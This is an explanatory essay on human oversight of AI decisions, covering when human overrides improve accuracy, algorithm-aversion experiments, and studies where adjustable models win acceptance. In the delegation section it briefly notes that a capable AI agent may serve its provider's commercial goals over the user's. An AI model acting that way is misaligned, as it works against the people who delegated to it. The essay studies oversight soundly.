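# Why people want to keep control over AI systems that outperform them, and what this means for human oversight

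## Delegation, control and when an override helps

Human control over an automated system means that a person can still make the decision or reject the machine's answer. Early researchers worried mostly that people trusted faulty systems too much. Some systems have since become more accurate than the experts who use them, and this created a different problem, which is that people overrule the machine when it is right. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes this with the German word *verschlimmbessern*, to make something worse by trying to improve it.

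Suppose someone shopping for a used car has to judge whether the asking price is reasonable or too high from a listing that gives photographs, mileage and year of registration. An AI model has assessed the same listing, and it is right more often than the buyer. The buyer could adopt the model's verdict, ignore it and judge alone, or look at it and keep the right to override it, that is, to reject or change it.

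Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent (a program that carries out several steps on a user's behalf) might take over, from booking travel to providing emotional support. In free-text answers, participants often said they wanted the agent to do much of the work while they stayed involved or kept the final say.

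### Three reasons for keeping control

The buyer may think they judge cars better than the model does, or they may simply want to choose their own car. They may also accept the model's verdict today but want a way to step in, in case the market shifts or the model turns out to favour the seller. All three motives lead to the same behaviour, but different evidence would show the buyer to be mistaken in each case.

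A belief about who is more accurate is the easiest to check, because the person and the system can be scored on the same cases. Someone who chooses a human judgment over an algorithm's although the algorithm is more accurate shows algorithm aversion, which often sets in after people have seen the algorithm err. But a person who is less accurate overall may still be better on some recognisable kind of case. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) asked 240 people to rate their own and an AI system's general ability to tell whether someone earned more than $50,000, and then to rate both again on each case before solving it or handing it over. People's general beliefs, especially those about themselves, anchored their later ratings. Participants also rated the AI higher on particular cases than their general opinion of it would suggest, a bias that disappeared when they saw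 figures on its performance. The study was exploratory, but the gaps between general and case-by-case ratings affected what people delegated more than how well they did, so a person's sense of when to hand over a case is a poor substitute for a score.

Showing that an AI scores higher doesn't refute a person's wish to decide for its own sake. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, respondents who expected automation to take away personal fulfilment wanted less automation, which is not irrational. But a person may not know how much expected payoff they give up by deciding personally, which economists call a control premium. The wish is well calibrated if the person would still want to decide after learning the size of the premium, and if the loss falls on them. The second condition holds for a buyer who overpays for a car they chose themselves, but not for a loan officer who enjoys exercising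 judgment, because the money at stake is not the officer's own.

A bargaining experiment shows how hard it is to isolate people's wish to keep control. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with help from a language model that outperformed human traders at the game. In one game the model proposed moves that the player could veto (the Advisor), in another it commented on the player's own proposals (the Coach), and in a third it could act in the player's place (the Delegate). When asked, 44 percent of players preferred the Advisor and 19 percent the Delegate, yet only access to the Delegate significantly raised a group's total gains. The model's proposals created more joint gain than the players' own in every version, but players with the Advisor or the Coach edited, overrode or ignored them. They may have wanted control,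 but some may have thought they traded better than the model. They may also have lost little by not delegating, since the evidence that delegating raised a player's own gains was only suggestive, while players who went without the model's help gained 21.6 percent more when others delegated.

People have a different reason for wanting to be able to step in later, which *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) explains using the economics of organisations. Nobody can write down in advance every circumstance that an agent will meet, so it matters who holds the right to decide when something unforeseen happens (the residual control right). Delegation is safe only when the agent's aims are close to those of the person delegating. Capability does not ensure this, since, as Wheeler and colleagues note, a very capable agent can still serve its provider's commercial goals. On changed conditions, *Human Oversight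 of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EDPS, the data protection authority for the European Union's own institutions, warns against assuming that a system will hand over to a person when it meets an unusual case, because many systems cannot reliably assess their own limits.

A record of high accuracy does little to answer this worry, because it concerns cases outside the record. The relevant questions are how likely the change is, how much harm it would do, and whether the person would notice in time and be able to act. The last question is easy to overlook. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A buyer who sees only the model's verdict has formal authority but not real authority.

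Calibrated resistance is reluctance to delegate that rises and falls with how likely the system actually is to be wrong and how serious the error would be. Resistance based on beliefs about accuracy or worries about later change may or may not be calibrated. This standard does not apply to the wish to decide for its own sake, because that wish does not depend on the system being wrong.

### When an override raises accuracy

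Many organisations respond to all of these concerns by putting a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) calculated when this makes decisions more accurate, for decisions with two possible answers.

Let *p* be the probability that the system is right. The reviewer's catch rate, *s*, is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. A final decision can then be correct in two ways. Either the system was right and the reviewer left its output alone, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *f*), or the system was wrong and the reviewer overrode it, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)*s*. (With only two answers, rejecting the wrong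 one yields the right one. With more than two it may not, and the reviewer's task gets harder.) So

accuracy with review = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*s*

Without review the accuracy is *p*. Subtracting it leaves (1 − *p*)*s* − *pf*, the errors removed minus the errors added, and this is positive only if

*s*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

Review helps when more than half of overrides are right. An organisation that learns the true outcomes can check this by sampling its overrides.

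The condition does not depend on how accurate the reviewer is when working alone. A buyer who is worse than the model at pricing cars may still improve on its estimates by objecting only when, for example, a test drive reveals a slipping clutch that no listing would mention. A reviewer about as accurate as the system can still do harm by objecting in the wrong cases. Comparing the accuracy of person and machine therefore shows which of them should decide alone, but not whether the person should have a right to override.

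A high rate of catching the AI's errors does not show that overrides improve accuracy either. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) covers ten datasets in which the AI was right 77 percent of the time. When people answered first and the AI then gave a conflicting wrong answer, they rejected it 80 percent of the time, but they also seldom changed their minds when the conflicting answer was correct. In another arrangement, the AI and a person answered independently, and a second person broke ties. These tiebreakers rejected wrong AI answers only 47 percent of the time, but the arrangement was more accurate because they so often sided with the AI when it was right.

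The familiar biases change the same two rates. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong, lowers *s*. Algorithm aversion raises *f*, and usually *s* too, because someone who distrusts all of a machine's output will also reject some of its mistakes.

Ceremonial oversight is human review that hardly ever changes a wrong outcome. Its catch rate is close to zero, and if the reviewer approves nearly everything, *f* is close to zero too and accuracy stays at *p*. The decisions are then no worse than the machine's, but a human signs them as if they had been checked. Meaningful oversight is review by someone who has the information, time, skill and authority to change wrong outcomes, and who does change them. EDPS adds that the person's involvement should improve the quality of the decisions. This addition matters because, as the override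 condition shows, a diligent reviewer with full authority can correct many errors and still introduce more than they correct.

So far every mistake has counted the same. Let a missed error (a wrong output that the reviewer lets through) cost *M*, and a false override cost *F*. Review removes (1 − *p*)*sM* of expected cost per decision and adds *pfF*, so it pays, leaving aside the reviewer's time, if

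*s*/*f* > [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*F*/*M*)

If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override, the required ratio falls to a tenth. In a yes/no decision, though, a false override also produces a wrong decision, so if the system and the reviewer err in the same directions, the two kinds of mistake do about the same harm. The harms differ when the reviewer can only stop an action. Wrongly holding up a bank transfer delays it by a day, while letting a fraudulent one through may lose the whole sum.

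### The same reviewer with a better system

A reviewer who catches half of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 4 percent of its correct outputs has *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.04, so the ratio *s*/*f* is 12.5. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, review improves accuracy only when this ratio exceeds 9, and this reviewer raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.914. If a new version is right 98 percent of the time, the ratio must exceed 49, and the same reviewer, working as before, lowers accuracy from 0.98 to about 0.951.

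| System's accuracy alone | Errors corrected per 1,000 decisions | Errors added per 1,000 decisions | Accuracy with review | Cost of a missed error at which review breaks even (false override = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 125 | 30 | 84.5% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 50 | 36 | 91.4% | 0.72 |
| 98% | 10 | 39 | 95.1% | 3.9 |
| 99.8% | 1 | 40 | 95.9% | 40 |

The reviewer stops helping once the system's accuracy passes about 92.6 percent. Above that point, the errors the reviewer catches no longer make up for the correct outputs they wrongly override. A reviewer who helps with one system can therefore do harm with a more accurate successor, unless a missed error is much worse than a false override. It would have to be about four times as bad at 98 percent accuracy, and about forty times as bad at 99.8 percent.

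Schoeffer and colleagues show that a reviewer can outperform the system only if they accept more than 2*p* − 1 of its outputs, where *p* is the system's accuracy. This threshold is 40 percent when the system is right 70 percent of the time, 80 percent when it is right 90 percent of the time, and 96 percent when it is right 98 percent of the time. The reviewer in the example accepts about 95.1 percent, so accuracy would have fallen even if the overrides had included every one of the system's errors.

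In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars 16 listings each, along with verdicts from a model that was right on exactly 75 percent of the listings used. At that accuracy, overrides help only if *s*/*f* exceeds 3. With the plainest display, participants caught 43.8 percent of the wrong verdicts and overrode 32.2 percent of the correct ones, a ratio of about 1.4, and reached an accuracy of 61.8 percent. With the fullest display, which added separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation, accuracy rose to 66.9 percent. It rose because participants agreed with the model more often, even though the share of wrong verdicts they caught fell to 35.4 percent. Across all conditions, overrides added an error more than twice as often as they fixed one. Participants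 received a fixed fee regardless of their accuracy, and people spending their own money might check more carefully.

Lie detection gives a closer parallel to the change of system. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw a weak model's predictions had an accuracy of 0.57, not significantly better than the model alone. Those who saw a strong model's predictions did much better, at 0.76, but the strong model alone scored 0.90.

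The worked example assumes that the reviewer's two rates stay the same when the system improves, but they probably change. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises older research that found observers detect a signal less well as it becomes rarer. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, found that participants caught hidden defects more often right after a visible failure, and that a single correct interaction in between weakened the effect. A better system would then make fewer errors, but reviewers would catch a smaller share of them. People may also override less as their trust grows, which would reduce the damage, so the figure of 0.951 is an illustration and not a forecast.

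The system's accuracy can also change, which is a good reason to want to be able to step in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes catching individual errors from handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Suppose the 98 percent system drops to 80 percent when conditions change. The same reviewer now raises accuracy to 86.8 percent, a gain of 6.8 points, compared with a loss of 2.9 points in normal conditions. If missed errors and false overrides are equally harmful, constant review would be worthwhile only if conditions were abnormal more than about 30 percent of the time. A reviewer who began overriding the system only after its accuracy dropped would get the gain without the loss, but would have to be able to tell that the drop had happened.

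## Forecasters who drop a better model after seeing it err

A reviewer who plans to step in only when a system gets worse has to judge the system by its mistakes. People tend to judge a machine's mistakes harshly, even when their own are larger. The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave the phenomenon its name. Berkeley Dietvorst told the radio programme Knowledge at Wharton that he had instead expected people to dislike algorithms at first and accept them once they saw how good the forecasts were.

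### The admissions experiment

In the first of the paper's five studies, 361 people played the part of an MBA admissions officer. For each of a series of real past applicants, they read eight facts, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted how well the applicant later did in grades, reputation among classmates and career. Each forecast was a percentile, so 80 meant doing better than 80 percent of the class. A statistical model built on the records of hundreds of past students made the same forecasts from the same eight facts.

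The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results. Another made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results. A third did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The choice applied to all ten applicants, and participants could not adjust the model's forecasts, though later experiments added that option.

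Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, report how many people in each group bet on the model. The right-hand column of the table comes from a later study in the same paper, in which people forecast airline traffic.

| What participants saw before choosing | Bet on the model: MBA applicants | Bet on the model: airline traffic |
|---|---|---|
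| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own results | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's results | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

In the admissions task, 24 percent of people who had seen the model's errors bet on it, compared with 64 percent of those who had not. People who had seen their own errors chose much as the control group did.

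Yet the model was better. Its paid forecasts missed by 22.1 percentiles on average, compared with 26.6 for the participants'. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the true results (1 would be a perfect match), while theirs had one of 0.16. The model would have earned a participant $1.78 on average and the participant's own forecasts $1.38, so people who chose their own forecasts could expect to earn 40 cents less, a loss of more than a fifth. This loss is not necessarily a control premium, because some of them may have expected their own forecasts to pay just as well.

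The model was also inaccurate, as its bonus of $1.78 means that fewer than two of its ten forecasts landed within five percentiles of the correct answer. With only 15 practice rounds and so much chance in the results, some participants saw themselves do at least as well as the model, which gave them a reason to bet on their own forecasts. The test statistics that Dietvorst and colleagues report imply that 61 of the 90 people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Of those 61, 19 bet on the model, compared with only two of the other 29. People therefore took some account of which had done better, but even among those who saw the model beat them, only 31 percent chose it, about half the share among people who had never seen it perform.

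### Airline traffic and other people's forecasts

In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of results, and the rule for paying them varied. Most still avoided the model. People paid for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the actual result, an easier target, chose the model less often than people whose pay depended on their average error. The easier target made them more confident in themselves but did not change their confidence in the model.

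Studies 3a and 3b used a different task, in which 410 and 1,036 people online ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers. The model's average error was about half the participants' (4.3 ranks against 8.3 in the larger study). Seeing the model's results still made people less likely to bet on it, but the effect was smaller than in the earlier studies. In the larger study, 43 percent of those who had seen the results bet on the model, compared with 57 percent of those who had not. In the smaller study, the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers counted only those who had seen the model perform better. The model's larger advantage may have reduced the effect, but the two tasks also differed in participants, pay and subject matter.

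Study 4 used the MBA applicants again, and its 354 participants chose between the model's forecasts and those of an earlier participant. Neither option let them decide anything themselves, so a wish to decide for its own sake could not affect the choice. Seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it. Overall, they bet on the model more often than people in Study 1, who chose between the model and their own forecasts. Attachment to one's own judgment may therefore add to the effect, but the evidence is weak because the comparison is between two separate experiments.

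### What people learn from a machine's errors

Participants in Study 1 rated their confidence in the model's forecasts and in their own from 1 to 5. Confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 among people who had not seen its results and about 2.6 among those who had. Average confidence in their own forecasts was between 2.5 and 2.7 in every group.

This loss of confidence was partly a sensible correction. The control group guessed that the model would come within five percentiles 47 percent of the time, when the true figure was about 18 percent. People who had seen only the model's results guessed 28 percent. But people also overestimated themselves. The control group guessed 37 percent for their own forecasts, when the true figure was about 14 percent, and people who had watched their own forecasts miss for 15 rounds still guessed 27 percent. Those who had seen both sets of results guessed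 37 percent for the model and 32 percent for themselves. Although on average they still thought the model was more accurate, 77 percent of them bet on themselves.

Lower tolerance for machine error therefore describes this behaviour well but doesn't explain it. One good reason to take a machine's error more seriously than a person's is that a fixed rule will repeat it. A model that overrates engineers will overrate the next engineer too, while a tired admissions officer may do better after a rest. Cade Massey, one of the paper's authors, accepted in the Wharton interview that models err consistently, but said the mistake is to assume that the human will stop erring. Unless future cases will be different, someone who has seen both forecasters scored on the same cases doesn't need this reasoning, because the averages already include both consistent and inconsistent errors.

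Later work by Dietvorst suggests that people make the wrong comparison. As the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes it, people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm meets some target, when they should ask whether it is better than the human. In one study, participants who learned that the algorithm usually fell short of their goal stayed with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. This fits an odd result from the 2015 studies, in which most people who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human. A target is a reasonable test when a person can reject both forecasts, for instance by postponing a decision until more is known, but in these experiments rejecting the model meant relying on a forecaster that was even further from the target.

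### Learning, exceptions and private knowledge

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants in the later studies to compare the two forecasters on particular abilities, on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). People thought the model was better at weighing information consistently, with averages between 2.1 and 2.5. They thought humans were better at learning from mistakes, with averages between 3.7 and 3.9, and at improving with practice.

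In seven studies reported in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume that an algorithm, unlike a person, cannot learn from its mistakes. People were more willing to trust and choose an algorithm when they saw evidence that it does learn, such as performance figures that improve over time.

If the human could learn and the model could not, choosing the human might be rational, provided the human overtook the model early enough to make up for the earlier errors. Participants in the 2015 experiments had almost no chance to do this, because the admissions task gave no feedback during its ten paid forecasts and the airline task had only one paid forecast. Practice also did not seem to help much. People who practised alongside the model missed by 26.7 percentiles on average during practice, and the average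 miss across all participants in the paid round was 26.6. The argument for choosing the human is stronger when a university is choosing a method to use for years, but the university could also retrain its model on each new class.

The belief that people are better at spotting exceptions cannot be the whole explanation either. Participants who judged MBA applicants thought humans were better at this (3.6 and 3.9 on the same scale), but those who ranked states by airline traffic saw no difference (3.0 in both studies). In both tasks, seeing the model's results made participants less willing to use it.

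The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), suggested that people may think they have information the model lacks, such as a sense of what kind of person chooses a particular degree. She also questioned whether a preference for human forecasts should be called an aversion, since people can prefer one thing without disliking the other. Private knowledge can justify a right to override the model, as it did for the car buyer, but it is a weaker reason to discard the model's forecast entirely, as participants who chose their own forecasts had to do. Whatever participants knew about students and degrees, their forecasts were still much less accurate than the model's.

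### The appeal of a near-perfect answer

Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed another explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity* (2020). To most people, the difference between a perfect forecast and one off by two feels larger than the difference between one off by ten and one off by twelve. Someone who feels this way will accept a higher average error in return for a better chance of being almost exactly right.

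Suppose a steady forecaster is always off by 4, while an erratic one is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The erratic forecaster's average error is 5, so the steady one is more accurate on average. But if a person's dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, their dissatisfaction is 2 with the steady forecaster and averages about 1.6 with the erratic one, so they prefer the erratic one. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the error, the figures are 16 and 50, so they prefer the steady one.

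Nine studies with 4,820 participants supported the idea. When two models had the same average performance, people preferred the one with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast, even though it was more likely to miss badly. In other experiments described by Chicago Booth, the researchers varied how predictable the outcome was and let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that followed the best possible strategy. As the outcome became less predictable, people chose their own forecasts more often. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own had a better chance of being perfect. No forecaster can be nearly perfect when much of the outcome depends on chance, and Dietvorst and Bharti concluded, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, that better technology will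 not overcome this resistance.

Whether this preference is rational depends on the consequences of errors. In a contest where only the closest guess wins, a near miss is worth no more than a wide one, so it makes sense to gamble on an exact answer. A shop that orders stock usually loses more money the further its forecast is from demand, so the same gamble is expensive for the shop.

Some apparent aversion to models may arise because people's aims differ from those the models were built for. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, gives the example of a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with a mean of 3.2 and with 5 as the most frequent result. A model built to minimise squared error will predict 3.2, which can never come up. A person who wants to be exactly right will predict 5. For that person's purpose, the model is the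 less accurate forecaster, so rejecting it isn't a mistake. Across 16 studies, people tended to predict the most likely outcome and preferred models built to do the same.

A taste for near-perfect answers does not justify the choices of the 2015 participants. The admissions task paid only for forecasts close to the true result, and the model made more of these than the participants did. In the larger airline study, the model ranked about 6 of the 50 states exactly right and the participants about 2. Every group in that study also rated the model as more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast. Among participants who expected the model to be perfect more often than they would be, 63 percent of those who had not seen its results bet on it, compared with 55 percent of those who had. A taste for near-perfect answers may explain why people resist algorithms in unpredictable fields such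 as investing, but it does not fully explain why seeing an algorithm err drives them away.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Most people in the control groups bet on the model. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that other researchers nevertheless cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms. In their own experiments they found algorithm appreciation, which means that people give the same advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person.

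In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound short of the truth, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people. Logg and colleagues scored how far each person moved towards the advice, so someone who went from 143 to 153 pounds, halfway to 163, scored 0.5. The average score was 0.45 for advice labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 for advice labelled as coming from people. Forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction showed the same pattern. Researchers in the field who were asked to predict the attraction result expected the reverse.

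These findings are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because the people guessing weights had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People often start with a favourable view of an algorithm and lose it when they see errors. Appreciating algorithms also does not mean that people rely on them enough. Logg and colleagues note that even advice from one randomly chosen person usually deserves a weight of about 0.5. The figure of 163 pounds deserved more than that because it was the average of 415 people's guesses, so participants relied on it too little under either label.

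Participants' preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's. People typically move only 30 to 35 percent of the way towards anyone's advice, so some of what looks like distrust of machines is too much trust in oneself. The preference also weakened with expertise. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. People whose job is to review a system's output are often experts with a view of their own, so both conditions commonly apply to them.

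Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) found in three online experiments that as a task got harder, people relied more on algorithmic advice relative to the influence of other people. This need not contradict Dietvorst and Bharti, because a hard task can still be predictable. Bogert and colleagues used tasks with a correct answer that a good enough algorithm could find, whereas nobody can reliably predict an outcome that depends on chance.

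Definitions of algorithm aversion also differ. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) include "softer" forms, in which people prefer human judgment without clear evidence about who performs better. Surveys on whether people would rather have a doctor or a computer can find only this softer form, and that preference may be reasonable when people know little about the computer.

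Two meta-analyses confirm that aversion to AI varies with circumstances. Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies and explained the mixed results by two perceptions. People favour AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for the decision to be personalised, and they tend to favour the human when either condition fails. The 2015 studies fit this account. Participants thought humans were better at treating each MBA applicant individually, but did not think so about American states, and seeing the model err put them off more in the MBA task. Zehnle and colleagues (2025) combined 440 effects and found that the measured resistance to AI also depends on when a study took place and on its methods. A 2015 experiment with a simple statistical model is therefore a poor guide to how many people would reject an AI system today, but better evidence of how seeing errors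 can affect trust.

Most of these studies measured only whether people used good advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, also measured whether people followed bad advice. They compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Participants had seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

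In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of all rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. When only rounds in which the AI was wrong are counted, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. The two groups rejected correct advice almost equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of rounds. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects the cadets from automation bias does not reduce algorithm aversion.

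The evidence about aversion is weaker than it looks. The public's results cover 1,592 rounds, roughly the number of easy rounds in which 702 people would have received any AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the participant had already given the answer the AI recommended. Someone who keeps a correct answer after the AI confirms it has not rejected its advice, so the similar rates reveal little about distrust. The result for wrong advice does not have this problem, because only people who started with the right answer could switch to the wrong one. The cadets did better during practice and so probably started right more often, which gave them more chances to be misled. The study cannot show that military training made the difference, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three years of growing familiarity with AI.

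The cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they were told about their adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when the experimenters described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when the description said it was still in testing. The public changed their answer in 11.7 and 11.4 percent of rounds, respectively. Judged only by these descriptions, the cadets' reluctance was closer to calibrated resistance, but in this experiment an adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right.

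## Forecasters who accept a model once they can adjust it

In the 2015 experiments, people who doubted the model could act on their doubts only by rejecting all of its forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later let people accept a model and still change its forecasts a little (*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 2016; in print 2018).

### The test-score experiment

In Study 1, 288 people came to a university laboratory and estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real American high-school students on a standardised maths test. They read nine facts about each student, such as the family's economic position and how many of the student's friends were not going to college. The researchers told them that a statistical model used the same nine facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned $5 if their average error was five percentiles or less, and $1 less for each additional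 five percentiles of error.

Before they began, most participants had to make a single choice between using the model and relying on their own unaided forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned them different rules for using the model. Some had to use its forecasts unchanged, some could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and some could replace any 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own. The remaining group did not have to choose. They saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

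Only 32 percent of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share was 76 percent when they could adjust the forecasts by up to ten percentiles, and 73 percent when they could replace ten of them.

Forecasters left much of the adjustment they were allowed unused. People who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues report in an earlier working paper on the same experiments that people who could replace up to ten forecasts replaced 8.5 on average, and that only 39 percent replaced all ten.

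As a group, the people who could alter the model's forecasts did better and earned more than those offered fixed ones. They were no better at forecasting themselves, but more of them relied on the model. Even those who could change the forecasts as much as they liked stayed close to the model, differing from it by 8.2 percentiles on average. The average difference was 18.7 percentiles in the fixed group, where everyone made their forecasts without seeing the model's.

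Greater acceptance does not always bring greater accuracy, though. The working paper reports a repeat of the experiment, in which 1,040 online participants did the airline-traffic task from the 2015 paper. The share choosing the model rose from 47 percent when its forecasts were fixed to 77 percent when people could replace ten of them, but the group that could replace forecasts was no more accurate. Some people in this group made large changes to the ten forecasts, and those in this group who rejected the model forecast especially badly.

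People also become more willing to use another person's forecasts when they can adjust them. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants an algorithm's forecasts and others the forecasts of another person, and told both groups that the forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46 to 69 percent and the share choosing the person from 21 to 41 percent. People seem reluctant to commit to any fallible outside source, and being able to adjust its answers reduces that reluctance.

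### Two percentiles or ten

Study 2 of the published paper (Study 3 in the working paper) tested how much it matters how far people can adjust the model's forecasts. The study recruited 816 people online. Among those who could not adjust the forecasts, 47 percent chose the model. The share was 71 percent when people could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent when the limit was 5, and 68 percent when it was 2. With about 208 people in each group, the true share could be as much as 12 points lower at the smallest limit than at the largest, but that would still be well above the share with no adjustment.

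Adjustments of up to two percentiles can do little to improve a model that misses by 17.5 percentiles on average. Moving every forecast the full two percentiles in the right direction would reduce the average error to about 15.5, which earned the same 20 cents in this experiment as 17.5. People moved forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average under this limit, compared with 2.6 when the limit was five and 5.0 when it was ten.

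Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecasts but did not particularly want more. If participants had valued being able to adjust the forecasts as a way to correct the model, they should have valued a limit of ten percentiles much more than a limit of two.

Each participant saw only one limit on adjusting the model's forecasts, however, so someone allowed to change them by two percentiles could compare that only with no adjustment at all. In *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025), 841 people compared human and algorithmic decision-makers side by side in financial and romantic settings. Both the degree of control and the expected benefits affected which one people preferred, and the relative importance of these factors depended on the setting. People may therefore notice how much control they have when they can see the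 alternatives, but a reviewer at work usually sees only the arrangement the employer has chosen.

### Satisfaction after the errors are known

People find it easier to accept a model once than to keep using it after it has made mistakes. The 818 participants in Study 3 made two rounds of ten forecasts. For the first round, the researchers randomly assigned each person to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them without limit. People who could not adjust the forecasts were less satisfied with their method than those who could. Those with a 10-percentile limit were about as satisfied as those with no limit.

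Everyone then learned their average error and picked a method for the second round. More than 80 percent of each group chose to use the model in some way, usually with adjustments. Among people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts in the first round, 30 percent now chose to follow it unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had not been able to. Having some control may have raised people's opinion of the model. But people who had used it unchanged had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not found out how inaccurate their own forecasts would be.

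The working paper also reports that only people who could not adjust the model became less satisfied and less confident after learning their errors. The published version omits this result because participants had also read about two other methods before giving their second ratings, and this might have changed their answers.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
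| Adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Adjust the model without limit | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.5 |

People chose these methods themselves, so differences in skill or care may explain part of the gaps. But the researchers randomly offered people either limited or unlimited adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better.

The difference between 17.9 and 18.2 could be due to chance, so the limited adjustments did not clearly improve on the model. The lack of harm does not show skill either, because small random changes would also have had little effect on the average error. If a forecast misses by 20 percentiles, a random change of five makes the miss either 15 or 25, which averages to 20. Random changes raise the average error only when they are larger than the original miss.

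### Replications and other kinds of control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 280 people with a new task, forecasting hourly bicycle rentals. Their model's forecasts were off by about 80 bicycles on average. The share of people who chose the model was 51.1 percent when its forecasts were fixed and 73.9 percent when people could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles.

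Bohlen and colleagues also gave half of the participants graphs showing how the model used each fact, such as temperature or time of day. Of those who saw the graphs, 63.9 percent chose the model, compared with 60.2 percent of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers calculated that detecting an effect on accuracy as small as the one they saw would take about 1,300 participants, so explanations may still help slightly.

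In this study, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can find and correct a model's shortcomings, but the evidence is weak. About 165 participants could both see and change the predictions, and roughly two in five of them beat the model. Someone who made small changes at random would beat it almost half the time.

| Task | Largest change allowed | As a share of the model's average error | Chose the fixed model | Chose the adjustable model |
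|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory | 10 percentiles | 57% | 32% | 76% |
| Airline traffic | 5 ranks | 116% | 47% | 75% |
| Test scores, online | 10 percentiles | 57% | 47% | 71% |
| Test scores, online | 5 percentiles | 29% | 47% | 71% |
| Test scores, online | 2 percentiles | 11% | 47% | 68% |
| Bicycle rentals | 50 bicycles | 63% | 51% | 74% |

The bicycle study therefore confirms that a fairly large allowance wins acceptance. It did not test whether a tiny one does.

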